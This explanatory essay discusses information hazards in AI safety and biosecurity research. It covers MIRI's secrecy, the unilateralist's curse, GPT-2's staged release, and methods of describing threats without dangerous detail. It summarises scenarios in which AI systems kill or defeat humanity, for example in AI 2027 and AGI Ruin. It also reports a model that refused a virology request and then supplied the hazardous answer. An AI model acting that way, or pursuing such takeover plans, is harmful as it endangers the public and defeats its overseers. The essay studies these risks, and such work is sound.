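MIRI's income held up better than it had feared. In 2018 it raised just over $5.1 million, 12% less than the year before, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. The policy can explain little of this, because it came late in the year and a boom in cryptocurrency prices had swollen donations in 2017. By December 2020 MIRI had received about $6.4 million for the year and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. About two thirds of that money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had supplied about a quarter in 2018. Large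 grants arrive unevenly, so two years are not enough to show a trend. Still, secrecy would tend to increase reliance on large donors, because a foundation can ask for a private briefing and a person giving $100 cannot. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called secrecy perhaps reasonable toward large private donors but a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI left full lists of its projects and spending unpublished because it wanted donors who would back unusual projects without a detailed justification for each, not because it feared speeding up AI.

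MIRI does not seem to have published an estimate of how much time its staff spent keeping secrets. Outsiders know about the social harm of this secrecy mainly from one former employee.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, left before Soares announced the policy but saw the beginnings of the secret research. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she wrote that many colleagues were working on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. Managers told researchers not to ask each other about their work, since anyone on a secret project might then have to admit it. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people working on similar things. MIRI also discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when powerful AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing this openly might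 make it arrive sooner.

Two months later, in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she argued that the secrecy was protected from criticism because judging whether it was necessary required information that it concealed. According to Taylor, MIRI constantly urged her to consider the harm publishing might do and never the harm of concealment. She thought secrecy had taken priority over doing research at a decent pace.

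Soares replied to the first post that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he felt she had misunderstood or misconstrued him in some of the conversations she described. He remembered frequent miscommunication between them. He said that his own memory more or less matched a comment by another colleague, who had been at MIRI for almost exactly the same period. That colleague agreed that MIRI had become secretive to some extent, but did not recall ever being forbidden to know, at least in broad strokes, what someone else was working on. The accounts therefore disagree about the rule against asking, and nobody produced a written version of it. MIRI may have told different people different things, or someone may have misremembered after four years.

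Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017 and named the secrecy as one of several causes. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the influence of people outside MIRI was a better explanation, but admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Outsiders can't settle that dispute. Taylor's simpler point, that being unable to talk about something frightening is stressful, fits Conjecture's later worry about lonely staff.

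Soares argued that researchers who keep their work from the world can talk freely with each other. If Taylor's account is accurate, the rule against asking colleagues about their work would remove that benefit and leave MIRI with the drawbacks of secrecy both inside and outside the organization. Taylor left too early to know whether any such rule continued under the 2018 policy.

### How the closed research ended

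MIRI said its new research was progressing steadily in its review of 2018 and again in December 2019, when it also said it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI quoted Soares as saying that the part of the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. It had moved too slowly given how much time they thought remained. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

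Soares did not know whether the work failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. Secrecy could have made the execution worse if outside critics would have caught mistakes sooner, but the failure alone does not show that it did. If a project this ambitious had a 10% chance of success when done in the open, it would fail 80% of the time if secrecy doubled that chance and 95% of the time if secrecy halved it. Someone who had thought these two effects equally likely should, after seeing the failure, raise the probability that secrecy did harm only from 50% to 54%. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any project that was unlikely to succeed.

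MIRI's public research offers a weak comparison with its closed research. In the 2025 fundraiser discussion, the MIRI employee praised the older mathematical program, much of it public, for ideas that became foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The dates do not quite match those of the closed research begun in 2017, so it is not clear that this was the same project. Even if it was, the two programs differed in subject and staff as well as openness, and outsiders could use only what MIRI had chosen to release.

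A technical account of what MIRI tried and why it did not work would be much better evidence. MIRI does not seem to have released one, though it said in 2020 that it might carry some of the ideas into later plans in a different form. It may have withheld an account because Soares and others still had some hope for the theory, and a theory that might work might also be dangerous. Without an account, other researchers cannot learn from the attempt and may repeat it.

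### The turn to public communication

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments might agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), MIRI's first newsletter since July 2022, reported that the communications team was growing. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the January announcement, arguing that research remained the organization's greater strength over the medium to long term.

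The 2018 policy governs technical results, not opinions about risk, and MIRI did not present any of this as a reversal of it. But one premise of that policy had changed. In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI's aim was research and "really genuinely" not outreach, so losing an audience did it little harm. By 2024 MIRI needed an audience, and it called candid communication a good default.

The change extended to at least one subject on which Taylor says MIRI had urged silence, which was when advanced AI would arrive. The January 2024 announcement included a poll from the previous autumn in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would match human abilities across the board. Their median answer was nine years. By then US senators were asking witnesses for their odds of an AI catastrophe, so publishing a forecast that seemed risky in 2017 may have carried almost no risk.

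## Showing drafts privately to trusted reviewers

A researcher who is unsure whether a result is safe to publish can ask a few people to read the draft first. Conjecture's policy provides for outside reviewers, but any researcher can ask colleagues without a formal policy. This helps even when the reviewers are no wiser than the author, because it reduces a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

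### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several people have the same information, any of them could publish it, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm, and each estimate is partly wrong. If publishing would be harmful, most of them will probably see that and stay quiet. But one person who is too optimistic is enough to let the information out, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the typical one. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

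If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful idea safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten people and a 5% chance each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, so one person would wrongly release the information about 16% of the time, and at least one member of a group of four would release it about half the time.

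Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each chose to keep it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

Now suppose that the same two reviewers read every proposal to publish, and both must approve. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the harmful idea, and their mistakes are independent, both approve it 0.25% of the time. The idea gets out only if at least one of the ten people proposes it and both reviewers approve it, which happens about 0.1% of the time (0.40 × 0.0025).

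Reviewers also wrongly block safe drafts. If each reviewer blocks 20% of them, only 64% get through when both of two reviewers must approve (0.8 × 0.8). The table compares some possible rules using the same error rates.

| Rule | Harmful idea gets out | Safe draft gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 40% | 100% |
| One reviewer | 2% | 80% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 0.1% | 64% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 0.3% | 90% |

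On these invented numbers, a majority vote among three reviewers looks better than giving each of two reviewers a veto, unless the harm is very large compared with the value of the safe drafts. Bostrom and colleagues also favor majority votes, because one person with an extreme opinion can't decide the result.

The gain is smaller when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as people in a small field often do. If the second of two reviewers repeats half of the first one's errors, both approve the harmful idea 2.5% of the time, and the chance that it gets out is 1%, ten times what it would be if their errors were independent. If all ten authors and both reviewers always made the same judgment, the chance would be 5% with or without review.

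Bostrom and colleagues also considered what people should do when they can't consult anyone, perhaps because describing the idea would release it. Such a person can demand stronger evidence of benefit than usual, or imagine how everyone else in the same position would vote and follow the majority. The right amount of extra caution rises quickly with the number of people in that position. Private review is a compromise between deciding alone and open debate, since only a few people learn the idea.

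It is less clear who should have a vote, and Bostrom and colleagues left the question open. Counting only the people who could publish leaves out anyone who thought the idea was bad and stopped working on it, which biases the vote toward release. For a draft about AI capabilities, that bias is a reason to include a reviewer who has chosen not to do that kind of work.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the advice to defer to a group. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among people with the same security clearance. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, goes further and argues that a general rule of deference would mostly slow progress, because loyalty, conformity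 and punishment of dissenters already hold people back. It recommends that people who want to stop something argue from its specific harms instead. Bostrom and colleagues had already answered part of this by suggesting that scientists may no longer be too reluctant to act alone, because science now rewards originality with prizes and careers.

One comment on that reply sensibly combines the two views by suggesting that people think independently and act collectively. The commenter points out that if most of a population takes its opinions from one guru, their agreement adds little to the guru's own opinion. A group of reviewers is only useful if its members are willing to disagree.

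### How a private review works

Private review has no standard procedure, but authors face much the same decisions each time, beginning with whom to ask. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a LessWrong discussion started by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, one author explained that authors usually pick the critics most likely to improve the work, and people they already know, who can expect a serious response to their criticism. This is a good way to find errors, but friends are likely to share the author's blind spots about danger. At least one reviewer should come from outside the author's circle, and at least one should know the subject well enough to see how somebody might misuse the result. Each extra reader might also leak the draft, so two or three is a reasonable number.

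The author can start with a short summary that describes the kind of result and the harm it might do, without explaining how it works. A reviewer can then decline before learning anything hazardous, point out that the result is already public, or suggest someone better. At this stage, the author and reviewer also need to agree on whether the reviewer may discuss the draft with anyone else and whether they can still publish similar work of their own.

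Reviewers who accept get the full text and some questions: who could do harm with the draft that they couldn't do already, who could use it to prevent harm, how soon others would find the same thing, and whether a less detailed version would serve honest readers just as well. These are more useful than asking only whether the draft is safe, which invites a quick yes. Reviewers should write down their answers before seeing anyone else's, because the first confident comment may sway the rest. A shared Google Doc makes this hard, because everyone can read every comment. One participant in Dai's discussion wanted a setting that would show comments only to the author, though the aim was to make reviewers less anxious.

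The author should also say beforehand whether the reviewers are giving advice or have a veto. Advice leaves the decision with the author, whose optimism the review is supposed to correct. But a veto can produce the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Under Conjecture's rule of unanimous consent, for example, one overcautious member can block a safe release. MIRI's closed retreats had a similar rule.

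When reviewers disagree, the author can bring in another one and follow the majority, publish only the parts that everyone accepts, or wait. Asking more reviewers until one says yes is unsafe because it recreates the unilateralist's curse, with reviewers in place of authors. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful draft, an author willing to ask ten of them has about a 40% chance of getting an approval.

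### What a reader may repeat

A reviewer may think the author's fears are silly. In such cases, alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposed that if another researcher tells you something they consider an exfohazard, you should not pass it on, even if you find it wrong, trivial or already obvious.

Ruthenis argues that alignment researchers across the field have very different pictures of how AI could become dangerous, and that the most accurate one probably looks unconvincing to most of them. If people feel free to repeat information that only someone else considers dangerous, the likely result is that either the information that really is dangerous leaks along with the rest, or researchers stop talking to anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

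Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid you to mention birds by telling you that birds are an exfohazard. Ruthenis therefore added an exception for anything you already knew or later work out yourself. In the most precise version of the rule, you must keep quiet about something until the date you would have known it without being told. For example, a person who would have found the idea alone within a week has to stay silent for a week.

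One reader called the proposal terrible, taking it to mean that if Alice freely described her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it dangerous, nobody could discuss it. The reader objected that some people think nearly everything is dangerous, so the most fearful person in the field would have a veto over everyone. Ruthenis replied that this was not the intention and that only the person who told you something can bind you to secrecy. The reader accepted that version but thought it added little to the ordinary rule of not sharing what someone wouldn't want you to share. Ruthenis answered that people respect a personal secret because it belongs to the person who told them, but they may see a claim about danger as a matter of fact and feel free to ignore it once they decide it is false.

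The narrower rule seems right for reviewers, and an author who can rely on it has less to fear from asking for a second opinion. But Ruthenis acknowledged that it has a gap. Hearing an idea can steer a person's research toward it, and they may then sincerely believe they found it alone.

The rule also creates a difficulty for authors, because a reviewer's reason for blocking a draft may itself be hazardous to share. For instance, the draft may supply a missing piece of something the author has never heard of. The reviewer can either explain the objection and trust the author to keep it secret, or ask the author to accept it without an explanation.

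### MIRI's check of logical induction

MIRI reviewed its theory of logical induction for safety before publishing it. The public record of this review is very short. In the 2018 announcement of MIRI's secrecy policy, Nate Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory was not dangerous. Salamon thought this looked odd from outside, because the theory involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, a still more abstract account of rational choice, which Salamon considered a more extreme example.

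MIRI does not seem to have said who did the checking, what they looked for, how long it took or whether anyone outside MIRI took part. Engineers still had no use for the theory in 2018, which suggests that the decision to publish was right. But this is weak evidence about the quality of the check, since a harmless paper would pass a careless review too.

### GPT-2 and Connor Leahy's copy

The other case, OpenAI's GPT-2, is much better documented. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns in training, and the largest had about 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It described the decision as an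 experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many critics called it a publicity stunt.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's next step, which the paper calls staged release. OpenAI published a larger version in May, another in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and let four research organizations study the versions it had not yet published.

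In June, Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich and later Conjecture's chief executive, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained his own copy of the full model. He had never worked with this kind of network. The project took about 200 hours and €600–800 of cloud services, plus a lot of free computing from a Google research program that asked for no formal qualifications. Leahy planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He also wrote a long essay defending the plan, invited readers to argue with him, and said he read every reply.

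OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. Its policy director, Jack Clark, and two researchers had an hour-long call with him. Leahy learned that OpenAI had debated the release much more than its announcement suggested, and heard more about possible dangers and how intelligence agencies work, but he was still not persuaded. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, and came to believe that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns by then. This reasoning had little to do with GPT-2 itself. Six days after his essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the model, although he still stood by most of what he had written.

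Leahy had also misjudged his own work. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, he reported that OpenAI had helped him establish that his copy was much weaker than the original. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and the copy scored 43.79. On another, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. Leahy had let his training and test data mix, and had taken his published samples from a half-trained version. He thought the copy was probably less dangerous as a text generator than even OpenAI's smallest model. It might still have saved someone computing time, but he called his decision not to release it mostly symbolic. The case therefore provides little evidence that private conversations can stop a dangerous release, but it shows that reviewers may find that an author is wrong about a result, as other laboratories did with the botulism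 toxin.

The review was also only partly private, and readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether it should have started in public. One thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI first and waited a few days before announcing. Another checked with Shlegeris, who confirmed he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement. An unknown student has few other ways to reach experts. A third reader thought Leahy took the arguments more seriously because prominent people treated him with respect, and guessed that he would have released the model out of spite if they had made the same arguments insultingly.

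Others besides Leahy had copies. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. It found these conversations difficult because they required candor about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. Restraint that depends on every group is fragile. If six groups decide independently and each has a 90% chance of withholding its model, the chance that all six withhold is only 53%.

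Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the work used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had again provided, and that the copy performed similarly to GPT-2 on most tests. The students had no earlier experience with language models. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because so many people could do the same, while releasing it would help others detect machine-written text. They had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. A reply might have led to a conversation like Leahy's.

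One group's decision thus overrode the restraint of all the others, as Bostrom and colleagues would predict. But their argument concerns releases that do harm, and this one apparently did not. When OpenAI published its own full model in November, it wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen neither code for this nor actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums, where the people interested in misuse showed little technical skill. The researchers could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals nearly as well, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model. One of OpenAI's partners had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

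Later evidence suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024), and much larger models were freely available. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) concludes that the harms OpenAI feared never appeared.

Clark had defended staged release to MIT Technology Review on other grounds, saying that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them. This resembles the argument that persuaded Leahy, which depends on whether holding back a harmless model makes people more likely to hold back a dangerous one. The evidence for that is mixed. According to The Decoder, staged release did not catch on, and companies settled on testing models and adding safeguards before launch. Anthropic did limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in 2026,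 after the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Those flaws were much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, so Anthropic may well have made the same choice without any precedent.

### Who gets to see the drafts

Researchers also circulate drafts privately for reasons unrelated to danger. Dai noticed that private drafts on AI safety often attracted about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for this research. Some comments came from people who almost never wrote in public. Dai thought this was wasteful, because authors left many of the arguments out of the published version. These impressions were based only on the drafts Dai received, and some of the comments only corrected typos.

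The replies suggest that secrecy is a fairly small part of the explanation. A member of the LessWrong team wrote that for many documents, secrecy matters less than feeling free to be wrong. Another person said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to write it. Google Docs also lets readers comment on a specific line. An author who works this way defended it as a division of labor: a small group refines early work, and the author then publishes something more reliable.

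Private review works less well for people outside the group. Dai felt anxious about commenting, because a poor contribution might mean no more invitations, and had gained access to a couple of important drafts only by hearing about them by accident and asking. Private groups can also share a mistake for a long time. After seeing a small sample of unpublished drafts on AI governance, Dai thought they all assumed that a reasonable investment in research would make advanced AI both safe and competitive. Many technical researchers doubted this. If Dai's impression was accurate, the writers had been showing their drafts to people who held the same assumption, and more reviewers of the same kind would not have helped.

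Some people would make private circulation the normal way to discuss new dangers. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the case for telling only those who can act on a new threat, because AI developers collect public posts as training data. The main drawback it identifies is that researchers outside the major organizations would find it harder to work on the risks that the leading groups take most seriously.

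Biosecurity has already gone some way in this direction, and an essay on the same forum about biosecurity work in the effective altruism movement describes the result. The essay draws on personal experience and on quotations from a mentor and draft commenters, several of them anonymous. Without a survey, it can show that complaints exist but not how common they are.

The main complaint is that junior people defer to their seniors' conclusions without learning the reasons. One researcher said that many of them fixate on a short list of approved ideas, such as protective equipment. The essay also says that staff at Open Philanthropy controlled access to the movement's recruitment efforts, were especially cautious about infohazards and had too little time to explain their thinking one to one. A sympathetic professor outside the movement also could not understand how it expected to solve a problem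 that it wouldn't discuss. The essay estimates that high-end respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion. Advocates will struggle to justify that sum if they can't describe the threat in detail.

The essay suggests a written guide to what counts as hazardous, a closed forum for vetted members, and a trusted person whom newcomers could text to ask whether a topic is safe to discuss. Texting a trusted person is the form of private review that takes the least effort, and it would suit someone who doesn't yet know any reviewers. A grantmaker at another funder, Effective Giving, replied that infohazards were only one cause of the field's secrecy, and that their own program could share much more just by dealing with the other causes, which included lack of time, relationships with donors and worries about public relations.

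## Describing a threat without its dangerous details

A reviewer who thinks a draft is too dangerous to publish will often accept a version with less detail. Which details the author can cut depends on what the text has to establish. An author arguing that companies should check who orders DNA from them has to explain that some orders could be dangerous, but doesn't have to say which sequence to order.

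Writers on AI catastrophe find it harder to leave out dangerous details, because skeptical readers ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone and may see a vague answer as no answer. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a writer is withholding a method or never had one. The best evidence is writers' own explanations of their choices, which many do not give.

### Scenarios of catastrophe

The simplest technique is to name a class of attack without giving further detail. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has two endings, and in the worse one AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. The story doesn't identify an organism or explain how to make one. This omission matters little because the story is mainly about how companies racing each other come to depend on systems they can't control, and that argument would be the same with a different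 weapon. The forecasters do explain another omission, saying they call their leading company "OpenBrain" to avoid singling out a real one. Because writers leave things out for many reasons, a missing detail is not in itself evidence of caution about hazards.

RAND reached a more skeptical conclusion using broad classes of attack. In a 2025 report on extinction risk, it examined what an AI would need to cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate interference with the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarized it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and argued that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for this to be easy, although RAND could not rule it out. A reader can judge most of that argument from facts about where people live and how they survive disasters, and knowing how to build the weapons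 would help very little.

Capability insights need similar care, and a writer can illustrate them with an example that is already public. *AI 2027* describes AI systems that reason in streams of internal numbers instead of written words, and cites a 2024 paper by Meta researchers. This gives readers a concrete example without revealing anything unpublished to a rival developer. It might still draw the rival's attention to a paper they had overlooked, which is Bostrom's attention hazard again. An obsolete example, such as a software flaw fixed years ago, avoids most of that problem, but readers may doubt that the danger still exists.

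Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, takes a different approach, which Yudkowsky calls a "lower-bound model". It describes one thing a sufficiently intelligent AI could do and argues that this would be enough to defeat humanity. According to the argument, a real AI would choose whatever worked best, so its plan would be at least as effective, and nobody has to predict what that plan would be. Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. He says he chose it because people have already analyzed in some detail what such machines could physically do.

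A lower bound suits a hazardous subject well, whether or not the writer chose it for that reason. The example only has to be possible for a superhuman system, so the writer can pick one that no human reader could carry out. But a lower bound is only as convincing as its example. *Contra EY*, a reply posted about a week later, complained that Yudkowsky was not very interested in how exactly an AI would destroy humanity. Its title includes the question of whether an AI could do so "without trial & error", which is reasonable to ask about any plan that has to work the first time. Refuting the nanotechnology example would not prove humanity safe, since the AI might have other options, but it would remove the support that Yudkowsky offered.

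When readers doubt an example of a threat, adding a second example of a quite different kind is usually better than defending the first with more detail, which makes the text more dangerous. If readers think each of two independent routes has a 30% chance of being feasible, they should think there is a 51% chance that at least one is. It also helps to choose a route with no dangerous details to withhold. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, for example, describes people gradually losing control of a world run by AI systems, without any exotic weapon.

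*AGI Ruin* also uses a stand-in example, and is unusually frank about it. Yudkowsky argues that someone may have to use a powerful AI to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one, for example by destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Yudkowsky then says that this is not the real proposal, because all the real candidates are too far outside acceptable political debate, and that the GPU example is a "mild overestimate" of how much power would be needed. The motive was political, but a writer with a hazardous example could do the same. Readers can allow for the difference because they know that the example is a substitute, why it was used and whether it overstates or understates the real case.

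Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the problem in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its middle part tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable, which they present as one way events might go. They are confident about how the story ends but much less so about the route, so they could replace any detail that turned out to be hazardous. For the same reason, a critic who finds a mistake in the story still has to argue with the book's general claims about intelligence and control.

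### Reporting a result without the recipe

Researchers can't change an experiment's results to make them safe, as writers can with the details of an invented scenario. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published in 2022 by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes one such experiment. Urbina worked at a small American company whose software proposes new medicines. For a conference organized by a Swiss government laboratory, the team used the software to look for poisons. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

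The team published the number of molecules, the time it took and a comparison with a well-known nerve agent, but not the structures of the new molecules. They also avoided the most dangerous half of the project by not making any of the molecules or investigating how anyone could make them, so they had no instructions for making them to withhold.

Urbina and colleagues admitted that these limits gave only partial protection. They wrote that they had gone as close as they dared and had still crossed a gray moral boundary, and that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They published the idea, which was the lasting hazard, because they wanted other drug designers to take it seriously. Their decision makes sense if most of their readers had never considered the danger and most people who might misuse the idea lacked the skill to do so.

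Withholding the molecules made the figure of 40,000 hard for readers to interpret. The software rated that many candidates as toxic, but nobody tested whether they were. If 90% of the predictions were wrong, 4,000 dangerous molecules would remain, which is still alarming but a different claim. An author can help readers judge such a result without revealing any new molecules by reporting how often the software is right about compounds whose toxicity is already known.

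### What the virology test left out

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. It measures whether they can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. SecureBio, the nonprofit that led the work, explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that the test concentrates on methods that could serve good or bad purposes. It leaves out general biology and "a small portion of virology material that we judged excessively hazardous."

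This is a good way to mention an omission. Readers learn that a small amount of material is missing and why, but not which subjects the experts considered most dangerous. SecureBio published a great deal about the rest. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

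SecureBio also published how AI models compared with human virologists. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

SecureBio did not give the exact size of the missing material, but a reader can work out how large it would have to be to erase o3's lead over the virologists. The worst case for SecureBio's conclusion is that o3 would have got all the hazardous questions wrong and the virologists would have got them all right. In that case, if these questions made up 10% of the longer test, o3 would have scored about 39% and the virologists about 30%. The scores would be equal only if the hazardous questions made up about 18%. The calculation is rough, because each virologist answered only some of the questions, but it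 suggests that leaving out a small portion did not create o3's lead. Authors who withhold part of a test could make this check easy by stating the percentage they removed.

Later results support this. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the virology test and 64.7% on a separate test about pathogens that an expert panel had identified as especially open to misuse. The two scores are not directly comparable because the questions differ, but the model beat every human expert on both tests. At least for this model, strong performance on the milder test extended to the more dangerous pathogens.

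The GPT-5.5 report shows how to quote a hazardous answer. To show that the model sometimes refused a request and then gave useful help anyway, SecureBio printed one such reply with bracketed descriptions in place of the dangerous words. In it, the model declines to assist with a "[dual-use objective]" and then names "[one correct answer]". Readers can tell what kind of content SecureBio removed and that the answer was right, which a plain black bar would have hidden.

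According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a second version of SecureBio's test, from July 2026, has 279 questions and also excludes explicitly hazardous material. Readers cannot tell from the lower number alone whether the missing questions were faulty, too easy or too dangerous. Anyone comparing a new score with an old one therefore needs to know which version each model took.

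### A trial designed to be publishable

High scores on a written test don't show that a beginner could use the same help in a laboratory. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains that in early 2025 it was still unclear whether beginners could. Its writer helped run a large trial on the question, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the result in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave all of them internet access and gave a random half access to AI models as well. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

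Hong and colleagues dealt with the danger when they designed the trial's tasks, and they do not mention removing any hazardous material from the paper. The participants worked with harmless bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease, and the tasks did not form one continuous procedure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer account from the nonprofit behind the trial, adds that this virus cannot naturally reproduce by itself and is generally simpler to build than influenza. The organizers also told participants what to achieve but not how, since finding a method was part of the test. A paper about such a trial can so describe every task in full without containing instructions for a weapon.

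An advisory board of experts on biosecurity, virology and national security also considered the ethical risks of publishing the study and authorized publication. Two of the board's ten members represented organizations that had paid for the study. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which might prefer a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues disclosed these ties and said the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

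The result was less dramatic than many experts had predicted. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in keeping human cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

The paper gives these numbers in full, so readers can see that the main comparison is largely inconclusive. Very few participants finished, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also disclosed that they lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, but before they knew which results came from which group. Their statistical plan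 and code are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

The safer design limits what people can learn about danger from the trial. A beginner who fails with a simple, harmless virus would probably fail with a harder one, but success would prove less, because real misuse would also involve getting materials, setting up a laboratory and combining all the steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence about current AI. By April 2026, SecureBio was testing a model that outscored every virologist who had taken its test.

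### The STREAM standard

AI companies run similar tests on their own models and describe them in model reports, which they publish when they release a model. Many of these reports omit basic facts about how the tests worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, to fix this. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons. Its designers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

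| Group | What a model report should tell the reader |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What ability the test measures, whose misuse of it would be worrying, which scores would suggest that the ability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there are, what form the answers take, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers |
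| Elicitation | Which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were on, and what the testers did to get its best performance |
| Model performance | Typical scores, how uncertain they are, how many times the model took the test, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people scored and who they were, or why a human comparison was not feasible |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, forecasts for future models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and notable disagreements |

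A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. Information published elsewhere doesn't count unless the report itself includes it. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two real reports using a late draft of the criteria to see whether their scores would be similar, and then clarified the wording.

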